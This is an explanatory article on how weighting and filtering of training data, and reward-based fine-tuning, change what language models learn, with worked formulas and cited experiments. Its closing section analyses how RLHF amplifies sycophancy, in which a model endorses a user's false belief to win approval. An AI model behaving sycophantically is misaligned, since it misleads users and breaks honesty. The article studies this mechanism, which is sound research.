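# How non-uniform sampling of training data changes what AI models learn

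## What it means to weight training data

Non-uniform sampling of training data means letting some examples count more than others when a developer trains an AI model. The models discussed here are language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They learn first from very large collections of text, such as web pages, books and computer code, then from sample conversations, and then from people's judgements of the model's own replies. Hardly any developer uses all this data evenly. Developers discard some of it, train on some of it several times, and in the later stages give extra influence to the replies that people liked. The resulting mix of examples that the model learns from is called the training distribution.

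An example's sampling weight is how much more or less often training uses it than it would if every example were equally likely to be drawn. Engineers also use "weights" for the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, which are referred to here as parameters.

### How a model learns from examples

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a government-backed review of the science, a model passes data through layers of connected nodes, and when it makes mistakes, an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections to improve its performance. A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or piece of a word, by assigning a probability to every token that could come next. The loss, which measures the model's error, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is 0.69 if that probability was one half,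 4.6 if it was one in a hundred, and zero if it was one.

Each training step averages the model's loss over a new batch of text, then moves each parameter slightly in the direction that would lower that average. Because each step depends on an average, a kind of text that fills more of the batches has more influence on the parameters, and this is the basis for nearly all the effects of sampling weights.

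Developers choose data at several stages of training, and the loss changes somewhat between them. In pretraining, the model learns language and general knowledge by predicting billions or trillions of pieces of text. The result is usually called a base model, but here "base model" means the model before whichever training step is being discussed. Supervised fine-tuning applies the same loss to chosen example replies, so the model learns to answer a question instead of continuing the text.

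Next, a person picks one of two replies to the same prompt, and a separate reward model learns to give each reply a score that predicts the pick. In the usual version, equal scores mean a predicted 50% chance for either reply, a one-point lead means a 73% chance for the higher-scoring reply, and a two-point lead means 88%. The loss is again the negative logarithm of the probability given to the person's choice. Some developers also use reactions from ordinary users, such as a thumbs-up. In reinforcement learning, the language model then writes replies, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. For mathematics and code, an automatic check of the answer can do the scoring.

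Developers continue to choose training data after they release a system. They often collect feedback from users and keep fine-tuning, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes, so users help supply the system's next round of training data.

### Four ways a weight enters

Repetition and filtering are the simplest ways to weight training data. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) describes both as assigning each example a whole number, the number of times it will appear in the final dataset. Zero removes the example, one keeps it, and any higher number repeats it. The number is based on some measure of usefulness. For instance, a method might estimate how likely a page is to be a Wikipedia article, then include the page with that probability. Upsampling, which raises the share of one kind of example, can repeat existing examples or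 add new ones of the same kind. These differ because ten copies of a page contain no more information than one.

The third method is to multiply the loss. The developer shows the model an example once and multiplies its loss by twenty, instead of showing it twenty times. The average gradient is the same, but training is less smooth because a rare example with a large multiplier produces an occasional large update instead of many small ones.

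Reward is the fourth, and it looks less like a weight than it is. *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) sets out the updates for supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in the same notation, where x is the prompt, y a reply, π the probability that the model gives to the reply, and r its reward:

- supervised fine-tuning: average over the example replies of ∇ log π(y | x)
- reinforcement learning: average over the model's own replies of r(x, y) · ∇ log π(y | x)

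The gradient ∇ log π(y | x) gives the direction to move the parameters to make the reply y more probable. Reinforcement learning multiplies it by the reward, so a reply that scores 2 counts twice as much as one that scores 1, and a negative score makes the reply less probable. Because the model generates the replies itself, a style that becomes more probable appears more often, and the reward then acts on it more often. Weighting a fixed dataset doesn't create this feedback loop. Optimisation pressure is how strongly training or selection pushes a model towards high-scoring replies.

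### What the weight attaches to

A training set might include conversations in which people ask about a rash. Doubling the weight of all those conversations gives the model more practice with skin complaints. Doubling the weight of only the reassuring replies leaves the questions unchanged but changes how the model learns to answer them. Weighting texts, as in the first case, and weighting replies, as in the second, can have very different effects on behaviour, for reasons explained in the next section.

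Some users often get more weight than others without anyone deciding that they should. If the developer samples conversations evenly, someone who has a hundred conversations with a chatbot has a hundred times the influence of someone who has one. Prompts can also get unequal weights when people rank replies to them. Ranking two replies to a prompt produces one pair, but ranking nine produces 36, so unless the developer corrects for this, the prompt with nine replies counts 36 times as much in the reward model. An error here has a wider effect than a badly weighted web page would, because the reward model goes on to score every reply in reinforcement learning.

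### How far a weight moves the mix

Suppose that a group makes up a share p of the data, and that training draws each of its examples w times as often as each example outside it. For every 1 − p from the rest, the group now contributes wp, so its new share is

wp / (wp + 1 − p)

Suppose a chatbot's log holds 10,000 conversations, and the user is in distress in 100 of them. The developer, or an automatic rule that favours emotional conversations, samples each of those 100 twenty times as often as the others. They then count as 2,000 conversations against the other 9,900, so they make up 16.8% of training, although they are only 1% of the log.

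Filtering can produce the same mix. If a filter keeps all 100 distressed conversations and only one in twenty of the others, the dataset will have 100 distressed conversations and 495 others, so the distressed ones again make up 16.8%. Because no conversation is repeated, someone reading the filtered dataset might well mistake it for an even sample.

The effect of a weight depends on the group's original share of the data. A weight of 2 raises a group's share from 1% to just under 2%, or from 50% to 67%. The distressed conversations would each need a weight of 99 to make up half of training.

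Real pipelines combine these steps. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, describe a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI whose training data are public. They sorted web text into 24 topics and, within each topic, into 20 tiers by an automatic quality score. In one example, they discard the worst 40% of the text and include the best 5% seven times. If all the text in between were included once, the best 5% would make up 39% of the resulting text. This is a simplification, because the number of copies actually rises with quality.

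Importance correction can undo sampling weights when they are known, but no correction can restore examples that a filter removed entirely. The method divides each example's contribution by its sampling weight, so the 2,000 draws of distressed conversations count as 100 again.

### Even sampling is not neutral

The target population is the people or conversations that the data are meant to represent. The training distribution can differ from this population even when every weight is 1, so it makes sense to treat an even draw as the baseline and other weights as distortions only if the collected data were representative to begin with.

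*A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (Kimura and Hino, 2024) defines a model's expected error as its average loss over a given distribution. Training lowers this average over the training distribution, but the model is used on the target distribution. Selection bias is the error that arises when an example's chance of entering the data depends on the thing being measured. The standard remedy multiplies each example's loss by the overall chance of selection divided by the chance of selection for examples of that kind, so rarely selected kinds count for more. The proof that this recovers the right average assumes that selection depends only on the input, not the answer. A log that keeps only the conversations in which users liked the reply violates this assumption.

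Web text has already been heavily selected before anyone assigns weights to it. To collect scientific documents, Ettinger and colleagues started a crawler from academic sites, avoided paywalled pages and gathered 238 million PDFs. Dropping non-English documents, spam and files that would not convert left 160 million. Removing near-duplicates left 156 million, removing documents with sensitive personal information left 148 million, and a final set of rules (no more than 30% tables, for example) left 108 million. Each step had a sensible reason, but together they removed over half the original documents. Sampling uniformly from the remainder therefore means sampling only from English-language, freely available, cleanly formatted documents that somebody chose to put online.

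Sampling evenly also requires choosing a unit, such as conversations or people. If 1% of a chatbot's users hold a hundred conversations each and everyone else holds one, then by the formula above, that 1% accounts for about half of all conversations. Sampling conversations evenly would therefore represent people very unevenly, and no sampling scheme could be even over both.

### Why developers weight data on purpose

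Developers have good reason to weight training data, because raw web text rarely matches the conditions in which a model will be tested. Albalak and colleagues consider the ideal dataset for performance to be the one that matches those conditions most closely. Common Crawl, the public web archive that most developers use, holds around 250 billion pages, many of which are of little use for training.

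Developers most often weight training data to improve its quality, and the gains are measurable. Ettinger and colleagues trained many small models on different mixes, fitted a formula that predicts test performance from the mix, and picked the mix with the best prediction, which gave heavy weight to science and software. In a larger trial, this mix produced better results on average than the natural proportions, but slightly worse results on 13 of 54 tests. When the team chose a mix using only mathematics or coding tests, the recommended proportions changed to favour those skills. The best mix therefore depends on what the developer decides to measure. Quality scores also depend on what the developer counts as good. The Olmo 3 score is based on how closely a page resembles approved examples, which include real chatbot conversations and answers from a Reddit forum for simple explanations.

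Good text is also scarce, which is why developers repeat it. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) mixed a practically unlimited source with a limited one, which was text in a particular language, on a specialist subject or of high quality. Repeating the limited source helped up to a point and then did harm. The right amount of repetition is hard to find in advance. *Repetition Mismatch* (2026) points out that a short trial run goes through the scarce source far fewer times than the full run will, even at identical proportions, so the mix that works best in the trial can be wrong for the full run. This error grows with the size of the model.

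Sampling languages evenly may be a poor use of training for rare languages. In *Online Language Adaptive Sampling for Better Distributed Cross-lingual Gains*, Nguyen, Gaschi and colleagues (2026) trained models on translated sentence pairs and sampled more often from the languages the model matched worst with English. With the multilingual model XLM-R, this beat even sampling by 0.67 points on average and did better in 64% of comparisons. The evidence for the method is weak on Google's Gemma 2 9B. The average gain was similar, at 0.60 points, but the method did better in only 51% of comparisons, and results varied between runs by far more than the gain.

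Developers also weight data for safety. They filter out harmful content and text containing dangerous knowledge, and they add examples of the conduct they want. A company might upsample conversations with distressed users so that its chatbot handles them better. Whether that works depends on the replies in those conversations, and on whether the chatbot's behavior changes only with distressed users or with everyone.

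### The kinds of evidence

Mathematical results show exactly what a weight does, but under assumptions that real models meet only roughly. Controlled experiments are the best evidence of cause. Researchers change the share of one kind of data, hold the rest fixed and compare the trained models. In a dose-response test, they raise the share in steps to see whether the effect grows with it. These experiments often use models smaller than commercial ones. Studies of what real or simulated users reward instead examine the link between people's reactions and the training signal.

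Reports on deployed chatbots cover the systems people actually use, but several things usually change at once in those systems, and outsiders seldom see the training data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists limited and inconsistent openness about training data among the main gaps in the evidence. Measurements of models' assumptions about their users can show that those assumptions are skewed. Attributing the skew to sampling requires further evidence, since a model could have acquired the same assumptions in other ways.

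## How sampling weights change what a model learns, and when they do not

Raising the sampling weight of some examples always changes the average loss that training minimizes, but it doesn't always change the trained model's answers. If the model can fit its data well, giving more weight to certain questions may not change its answers, while giving more weight to certain answers shifts them by an amount we can predict with simple arithmetic.

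### The weighted objective

Suppose that a dataset holds N examples, and write ℓᵢ(θ) for the loss on example i of a model with parameters θ. Even sampling lowers the plain average of these losses. If example i has sampling weight wᵢ, and the weights average 1, training lowers

L(θ) = (1/N) Σᵢ wᵢ ℓᵢ(θ)

A developer can give example i a weight of wᵢ in two ways. One is to draw every example with probability 1/N and multiply its loss by wᵢ, which gives an expected gradient of Σᵢ (1/N) · wᵢ ∇ℓᵢ(θ). The other is to draw example i with probability wᵢ/N and leave its loss unchanged, which gives Σᵢ (wᵢ/N) · ∇ℓᵢ(θ). The two sums are equal, so drawing an example w times as often moves the parameters, on average, exactly as multiplying its loss by w does. Engineers were already using the two methods interchangeably when *Upsample or Upweight?* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2024) proved that they match for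 groups of data such as languages.

Training on the chatbot log from the previous section is rougher with multiplied losses than with weighted sampling. Scaled to average 1, the weights are 16.8 for the 100 distressed conversations and 0.84 for the other 9,900. Suppose each step uses one conversation and every conversation's gradient has length 1. With weighted sampling, every step has length 1. With multiplied losses, 99% of steps have length 0.84 and 1% have length 16.8, so the mean squared length is 3.5 times as large.

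Li and colleagues measured this difference in a translation model that learned from 56 million English–Czech sentence pairs and 600,000 English–Romanian pairs. The size of the gradient varied more between batches with multiplied losses (a variance of 2.25) than with weighted sampling (0.62). The model also learned faster with weighted sampling, although both methods reached the same loss on held-out sentences given enough steps.

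Upsampling can speed up learning, but a model that sees the same few examples over and over may memorise their wording. When the team paired Romanian with French, which had 40 million sentence pairs, their strongest setting raised Romanian's share of training from 1.5% to 30%. Each Romanian pair then came up about 29 times as often as each French one. The model began to overfit Romanian, getting worse on new sentences, before it had finished learning French. Multiplying the loss instead would probably only delay the overfitting, since the expected gradient is the same. To address this, the team upsampled the rare languages heavily at first and returned to natural proportions halfway through. In a test with eight languages, this raised scores on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, by 3.1 points for the rarest languages and lowered them by 0.2 points for the common ones, compared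 with using natural proportions throughout.

### Sampling in proportion to error

Some methods recompute each example's weight during training from the model's error on it. This can change which quantity the model learns to predict.

The clearest analysis comes from reinforcement learning for video games and simulated robots, where a program stores its past experiences and keeps retraining on draws from the store. Prioritised experience replay draws the experiences with large prediction errors more often. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2020), in *An Equivalence between Loss Functions and Non-Uniform Sampling in Experience Replay*, proved that this amounts to using a different loss. Let δᵢ be the error on experience i and prᵢ its priority, so that the chance of drawing it is proportional to prᵢ. A loss L₁ with even sampling has the same expected gradient as a loss L₂ with prioritised sampling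 if, for every i,

∇L₁(δᵢ) = (prᵢ / λ) · ∇L₂(δᵢ)

where λ is the average priority and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the model's output.

In the simplest case, L₁ is half the squared error, L₂ is the absolute error, and the priority is the size of the error. Suppose two experiences have errors of 1 and −3. The gradient of half the squared error is the error itself, so its average under even sampling is (1 − 3)/2 = −1. The gradient of the absolute error is 1 for a positive error and −1 for a negative one. Sampling in proportion to the size of the error draws the first experience a quarter of the time and the second three quarters of the time, so the average gradient is ¼ − ¾ = −½. The two averages have the same direction, and their lengths differ by the factor λ, which is 2 here.

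These losses have different best predictions. Suppose one situation has led to outcomes of 0, 0 and 9. With even sampling, absolute error is lowest at the median, 0. Sampling in proportion to error turns it into squared error, which is lowest at the mean, 3. A developer who starts from squared error and samples in proportion to error in effect minimises the cube of the error, and the best prediction rises to about 3.7. In both cases, the sampling gives the outlier more influence without any change to the loss function or the stored data. On a standard benchmark, Fujimoto and colleagues replaced prioritised sampling with even sampling and a suitably altered loss, and performance did not drop. Some of the benefit that researchers had credited to seeing hard examples more often therefore came from the change of loss.

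Researchers also weight language-model training data by error. *DataFlex* (2026) mentions a method that gives larger weights to text with higher loss and reports better results from it. If the weight equaled the loss, training would in effect lower the average squared loss, and text with very high loss, whether difficult or merely garbled, would count for more.

### Weighting replies by reward

In reward-weighted fine-tuning, the developer collects replies, scores each one, and multiplies its loss by its score. Let μ(y | x) be the share of reply y among the collected replies to prompt x, and let R(x, y) be its reward, which must not be negative. For each prompt, training raises

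Σ_y μ(y | x) · R(x, y) · log π(y | x)

where π is again the model's own probability. A sum of this form, with probabilities that must add up to 1, is highest when each probability is proportional to the number multiplying its logarithm. The model therefore ends at

π*(y | x) = μ(y | x) R(x, y) / Σ_y′ μ(y′ | x) R(x, y′)

The model learns to imitate the data distribution multiplied by reward, as Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025) describe for language models in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*.

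Suppose that reply A makes up 0.6 of the replies to some prompt and has a reward of 1, while reply B makes up 0.4 and has a reward of 3. The products are 0.6 and 1.2, which add up to 1.8. After training, the model gives A with probability 0.6/1.8 = 1/3 and B with probability 1.2/1.8 = 2/3. B has gone from the minority reply to the usual one, but the model still gives the worse reply a third of the time. Ordinary reinforcement learning would instead push the model towards always giving B, which earns the highest average reward. (A second round of reward-weighted fine-tuning on the model's new replies would start from 1/3 and 2/3 and push further towards B.)

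The zero point of the reward scale matters. Adding 10 to both rewards leaves B ahead by the same two points, but the products become 6.6 and 5.2, and A stays in front with 56%. Doubling both rewards leaves the shares unchanged. Le Roux and colleagues prove that, in general, adding a constant to every reward pulls the model back towards the distribution of the original data, and subtracting one pushes it away. Some developers avoid the problem by weighting by an exponential of the reward, which makes added constants cancel.

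The scheme fails when rewards are negative, because the objective can then rise without limit as the model makes a disliked reply less probable. With a fixed dataset, nothing stops this from ruining the model. Dropping the disliked replies avoids the problem, but the model then learns nothing from them.

### Weights on prompts and weights on replies

The same algebra covers any sampling weight. Let p(y | x) be the share of reply y among the training replies to prompt x, and let the weight w(x, y) depend on either or both. A model capable enough to fit each prompt separately ends at

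π*(y | x) = p(y | x) w(x, y) / Σ_y′ p(y′ | x) w(x, y′)

If the weight depends only on the prompt, it is the same number in every term, so it cancels and leaves π*(y | x) = p(y | x). If it depends on the reply, it does not cancel, and the odds between two replies are multiplied by the ratio of their weights.

In the earlier example of a user who asks about a rash, suppose 70% of the replies in the data are reassuring and 30% advise seeing a doctor. Doubling the weight of every rash conversation gives the two kinds of reply weights of 1.4 and 0.6, which is still 70% to 30%. Doubling the weight of only the reassuring replies gives 1.4 and 0.3, so the model reassures 82% of the time. Both changes would look much the same in a summary of the training data, since each adds conversations about rashes.

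Many real weights have no obvious connection to the prompt or the reply. For example, a developer might favour recent conversations, popular threads or active users. The formula still applies if w(x, y) is the average weight of all examples with that prompt and reply. Suppose an older version of the chatbot reassured people more often than the current one. Favouring recent conversations then gives reassuring replies a lower average weight, so the model will reassure less, even though the weights depend only on dates. Weighting leaves the mix of replies to a prompt unchanged only when the average weight is the same for every reply to that prompt.

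Weights on pretraining documents rarely meet this condition. A document has no separate prompt and reply, because each word continues the words before it and is context for the words after it. For example, a sentence that begins "The safest treatment is" can end differently on hospital websites and in forum posts. Giving hospital websites more weight makes their topics more common in training, and it also raises the probability of their endings wherever the two sources share an opening.

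### Limited capacity and shared patterns

The cancellation assumes a model that can treat every prompt separately, with room to store whatever it needs. Real models fall short of this.

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, tested the effect of limited room directly. They mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text and trained models from scratch. Each biography gave a person's birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, and the models were tested on completing sentences about these facts. A model with 410 million parameters scored close to zero when biographies made up 30% of training or less, and 80% when they made up 40%. By the formula, the share of biographies should not have mattered, because each question had only one answer in the data. Longer training barely helped. At a share of 20%, a 70-million-parameter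 model was trained on each biography about 3,000 times and still recalled almost none of them.

Gu and colleagues compare this to packing a knapsack. A model of limited size lowers its average loss the most by storing whatever reduces loss most per unit of space. When the biographies' share of the training data is below a threshold, storing them reduces loss less than storing more patterns from the web text, so the model stores the web patterns. The team found similar thresholds in models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. But the biographies contained hundreds of thousands of random facts, which take up a lot of space. A habit such as reassuring people takes up very little, so its threshold is probably much lower.

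Even when a model has spare capacity, sampling weights can change its replies because of how it generalises. Most prompts that a chatbot receives are new, and it answers them using patterns learned from prompts that it treats as similar. Suppose that, in the training data, 80% of replies to distressed users are comforting, as are 20% of replies to everyone else. A model that can tell the two groups apart learns both rates, however the groups are weighted, but a model that can't learns one overall rate. If distressed users make up 1% of the data, that rate is 20.6%. If the developer gives their conversations 20 times the weight of the others, it rises to 30.1%, so the model comforts calm users well above the 20% rate in the data. Real models fall between these two cases.

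In fine-tuning on mathematics, the effects of upsampling also spread to other tasks, but they were beneficial. In *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026), the researchers grouped training problems by how a very small model's loss on them had changed during training, then upsampled selected groups. Accuracy rose both on tests resembling the training problems and on tests containing other kinds of mathematical task.

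### Weights that fade

Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, reported that some weights stop mattering if training goes on for long enough. They trained a network to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 images of each from CIFAR-10, a standard image collection. They varied the ratio between the two classes' loss weights from 256:1 to 1:256 and trained for 1,000 epochs, or full passes through the data. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network labelled as dogs, but by the end they had no clear relation to that number.

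The differently weighted networks also tended to agree on individual images. Byrd and Lipton trained networks with each weighting from nine random starting points and took a majority vote. On average, 82% of the 17 weightings agreed on an image's label, compared with 78% of networks that had the same weighting but different starting points. The majority vote raises the first figure a little by removing some of the randomness, but the weights clearly made little lasting difference. BERT, an early language model, behaved the same way when they fine-tuned it to judge whether two sentences had the same meaning, but only after more than 100 epochs. People typically fine-tuned BERT for three or four.

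The formula for π* explains what happened on the training images. Each image had a single label, so p(y | x) was 1 for that label. The weight depended on the label, but it still cancelled because it appeared in both the numerator and the denominator. The result was the same when Byrd and Lipton deliberately mislabelled 5% of the images, because each image still had only one label and the network could still memorise it.

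Once a network classifies every training image correctly, it can keep lowering the loss by enlarging its scores. The loss on an image then falls roughly as e to the power of minus its score, so multiplying that loss by 256 has the same effect as subtracting about 5.5, the natural logarithm of 256, from the score. This is a large change when scores are around 5 but a trivial one when they reach several hundred. In the long run, the boundary between cats and dogs, which determines how the network classifies new images, depends on where the hardest training images lie and very little on their weights.

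Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) proved theorems about this in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*. When a linear model can separate the training data perfectly, it approaches the boundary with the widest margin between the classes whatever the weights, which affect only how fast it gets there. The bound on the remaining gap shrinks only in proportion to 1/log t after t training steps, so halving it means squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million. When the model can't separate the data, it has to make some errors, and the weights determine which ones, however long it trains.

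This theory also helps explain the exceptions. L2 regularisation penalises large parameters, which keeps the scores from growing, and Byrd and Lipton found that it restored part of the weights' effect. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, doesn't limit the scores and didn't restore any of the effect. Batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network, also preserved some of the effect, though Byrd and Lipton could only guess why. Stopping training early works like L2 regularisation because it ends training before the scores grow large.

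More recent work has tracked the effect of weighting over the course of training. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a small network on four kinds of handwritten digit, two with 100 images each and two with only 10. With the ordinary loss, the network could distinguish the common digits from each other by step 40 but the rare ones only by step 183. With extra weight on the rare digits, it learned all the distinctions by about step 70. In their simplified mathematical model, both versions eventually reach the same solution.

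### Whether weights fade in language models

An image has one label, but a short piece of text can occur thousands of times in a large corpus with different words after it. Thrampoulidis (2024), in *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models*, analysed how this affects what a model learns. In one example, a sentence describes a woman as excellent at her role and then names the role. If "doctor" follows that context three times as often as "lawyer", the model's probabilities for the two words settle at a ratio of 3 to 1 and stay there with further training. Doubling the weight of the texts with "lawyer" permanently changes the ratio to 3 to 2. The frequency of the context itself scales only that context's share of the loss, not the ratio. The effect of the weights fades only for words that never follow the context, whose probabilities shrink towards zero.

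The proof covers a linear model with a fixed representation of each context and more dimensions than distinct contexts. Large language models are not linear and have far fewer dimensions than contexts, so the result is a useful guide but isn't guaranteed to hold for them. The result also depends on contexts recurring. A long prompt in a fine-tuning set usually occurs once, with one reply, and a model that memorised the whole set would be in the same position as the network with the cats and dogs.

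Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tests most directly whether language models reproduce the frequencies of competing answers. The training corpus contained 5,000 mathematical problems, each once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that matched frequencies would give the correct solution 50% of the probability shared between it and the possible wrong ones. When the wrong solutions followed one consistent false rule for each type of problem, models with 3.5 million to 86 million parameters gave the correct one between 43.5% and 48.8%. Most of the shortfall arose because the wrong solutions were slightly shorter. Among solutions of equal length, the range was 46.7% to 49.3%.

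When the mistakes were random, the 86-million-parameter model gave the correct solution a 59% share, so it had partly filtered out errors that followed no pattern. One false rule, which altered only the first multiplication in a problem, also left the correct solution at 55.6%. In models with up to 3 billion parameters, the correct share fell from about 5 points above 50% to 7 points below it when the model could learn to predict the wrong answer. These departures from 50% are small compared with the effect of an ordinary sampling weight, since doubling the weight of one of two equally common answers should raise its share from 50% to 67%. The experiment used small models and tested them on problems from their own training data, but it supports the formula as a first approximation, particularly for consistent errors.

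Larger models also respond to weights at the training lengths that developers use. In *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025) compared ordinary fine-tuning with Dynamic Fine-Tuning, a method proposed in *On the Generalization of SFT*. Dynamic Fine-Tuning multiplies the loss on each token by the probability that the model already gives it. On 10,000 mathematical problems, seen once each, a 7-billion-parameter model had an average test score of 16.7% with ordinary fine-tuning and 27.8% with these weights. On 10,000 medical questions, seen three times each, another model of similar size scored 33.4% with ordinary fine-tuning and 29.2% with the weights, below its score of 31.4% before any fine-tuning. With 100,000 medical questions, the weights helped again, by about 2 points.

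These weights follow the model's own probabilities, so they change the loss, much as prioritised sampling does in experience replay. Multiplying ∇ log π by π gives ∇π, so training maximises the probability of the example replies instead of its logarithm. If 60% of the example replies are A and 40% are B, the best policy under this objective always gives A. That may suit mathematics, where one good method is enough. The comparison is therefore strong evidence that weights matter in short training runs, but weaker evidence about weights that stay fixed.

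Weights may matter less in longer fine-tuning runs. In *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two models on worked mathematical solutions for about ten epochs. The entropy of the models' output, which measures how widely they spread probability over possible next tokens, dropped sharply after each epoch, which the team read as a possible sign of overfitting. A model trained until it was nearly certain of every training reply would be approaching the conditions in which weights lose their effect. Model size might also matter, since *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) cites earlier findings that loss weights affect larger deep models less than smaller ones. Pretraining usually stays far from these conditions, because the model sees most of the web text only once or a few times and never comes close to fitting it all. *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026), a survey,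 describes reweighting as one of the most prominent tools for improving training data, which suggests that its effects do not usually wear off.

### Undoing a weight

Importance correction multiplies the loss ℓ(x) on examples of kind x by q(x)/p(x), where p(x) is their share of training and q(x) is their share of the target population. The expected loss is then Σ p(x) · [q(x)/p(x)] · ℓ(x) = Σ q(x) ℓ(x), which is the average loss over the target population.

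The correction is right on average, but it adds noise, and it adds much more when a rare group was undersampled and has to be weighted up than when it was oversampled and has to be weighted down. Suppose that a developer has 10,000 conversations, of which 16.8% involve distress, and wants results for a population in which only 1% do. The multipliers are 0.06 for the distressed conversations and 1.19 for the others. The effective sample size, usually calculated as the squared sum of the multipliers divided by the sum of their squares, is about 8,500 evenly weighted conversations. If the data contain 1% and the developer wants 16.8%, the multipliers are 16.8 and 0.84, and the effective sample size is only about 2,800.

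Practitioners often accept some bias in exchange for less noise. Kimura and Hino describe two ways to do this. One raises each multiplier to a power between 0 and 1. For example, a power of one half reduces a multiplier of 16 to 4. The other caps the multiplier by replacing p(x) in the denominator with a blend of p(x) and q(x).

Long replies make the noise much worse. When a developer reuses replies that an older version of the model wrote, the multiplier for a reply is its probability under the current model divided by its probability under the old one. Le Roux and colleagues point out that this is a product of one ratio per token. If the current model gives each token a probability 5% higher than the old model did, the multiplier for a 200-token reply is about 17,000. If each probability is 5% lower, the multiplier is about 0.00004. A few replies can then dominate an update. Le Roux and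 colleagues cap the multiplier at 1 for replies with negative rewards and drop it for the others. In their tests on school mathematics problems, an 8-billion-parameter model kept improving with this method as it moved away from the version that had written the replies, while the uncorrected method made the model worse.

Correcting for uneven sampling with loss weights can also fail because the network has fitted all its training data. Byrd and Lipton removed some of the cat or dog images from the training set, and the network labelled more test images as the class that remained complete. Adjusting the loss weights to compensate did not remove this imbalance in the predictions. Removing images takes away information about where the boundary between the classes should lie, and the effect of the compensating weights fades in a network that fits all its training data.

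When a sampling weight depends only on the prompt, a sufficiently capable model may need no correction, and correcting anyway just adds noise. Weights that depend on the reply need correcting most, but developers usually know the least about them. For example, to correct a log of replies that users marked with a thumbs-up, a developer would need to know how likely users were to click it for each kind of reply, including replies that nobody marked.

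## Why optimising for approval increases agreement with false beliefs

If the people who compare replies tend to favour agreement, the reward model learns to score agreeing replies higher. Reinforcement learning then makes those replies more common, even when the user is wrong. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out the mathematics of this process in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, and sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement.

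The theorems define sycophancy more narrowly, as endorsing a false belief that the prompt conveys. In one example, a user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise, and adds that they think the answer is yes but aren't sure. Answering yes would be sycophantic, while explaining that muscle can't turn into fat would be corrective. The belief can also be implicit, as when someone asks why so-called experts lie about climate change.

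Shapira and colleagues write A(x, y) for how strongly reply y endorses the belief in prompt x, on a scale from 0 to 1. They define a model's sycophancy as the average of A over its replies to prompts that convey false beliefs. This definition excludes agreement with true beliefs and mistakes the model would make whatever the user believed.

### Reward as an exponential weight

To keep reinforcement learning from pushing the model towards always giving its highest-scoring reply, developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the base model. For each prompt, training then maximises

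E_π[r(x, y)] − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π_base)

The first term is the average reward of the model's replies. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π/π_base) over those replies. It is zero when the two models are identical and grows as they become more different. β is the optimisation pressure, and a larger β reduces the penalty for differing from the base model.

The best possible model under this objective is

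π*(y | x) = π_base(y | x) · e^(βr(x, y)) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the average of e^(βr) over the base model's replies, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, take logarithms and solve for the reward, which gives r = (1/β) · [log(π*/π_base) + log Z]. Putting this into the objective turns it into

(1/β) · log Z − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π*)

Training can't change the first term. The second is at most zero, and reaches zero only when π equals π*.

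Training with this penalty gives each of the base model's replies a sampling weight of e^(βr)/Z. A one-point lead in reward multiplies a reply's odds against another by 2.7 when β is 1, and by 20 when β is 3. Because the weight depends on the reply, it changes the relative odds of different replies to the same prompt, whereas a weight that depended only on the prompt would cancel out.

Real training only approximates this optimum, because it runs for a limited number of steps and can't treat every prompt separately.

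Best-of-N sampling also reweights the base model's replies, but without any training. The system draws N replies to the prompt and returns the one with the highest reward. Let U(y) be the share of the base model's replies that score no higher than y. A reply y is returned if the other N − 1 draws all score lower, which happens with probability U(y)^(N−1). Since y could be any of the N draws, its weight is N · U(y)^(N−1). With 16 draws, a reply at the 90th percentile of reward has a weight of 3.3, and one at the median has a weight of 0.0005.

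This formula is exact unless replies tie. It depends only on how the replies rank, so doubling every reward doesn't change the result. In the exponential formula, doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling β.

### When agreement rises

Let g be any measurable trait of a reply. Shapira and colleagues prove that the average of g changes by

Cov(g, e^(βr)) / Z

The covariance, taken over the base model's replies, is the average of the product of two quantities minus the product of their averages. It is positive when replies with the trait tend to have higher weights than replies without it. For best-of-N sampling, the change is N · Cov(g, U^(N−1)).

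The result is simpler when a reply either agrees with the false belief or doesn't. Let p be the share of the base model's replies that agree, m₁ the average of e^(βr) among them, and m₀ the average among the others. The agreement rate then changes by

p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z, where Z = p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀

Suppose the base model agrees 40% of the time, m₁ is 1.5 and m₀ is 1. Z is then 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, and the change is 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.5 / 1.2 = 0.1, so agreement rises from 40% to 50%. Upsampling agreement by a factor of w = m₁/m₀, here 1.5, has the same effect, because the formula for upsampling a group, wp / (wp + 1 − p), also gives 50%.

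If the base model agrees only 2% of the time, with the same m₁ and m₀, then Z is 1.01 and the change is 0.02 × 0.98 × 0.5 / 1.01, or about 0.0097. Agreement rises by about one percentage point, to 3%. The increase is small when the base model gives the right answer almost regardless of what the user believes, because the model produces few agreeing replies for the reward to amplify.

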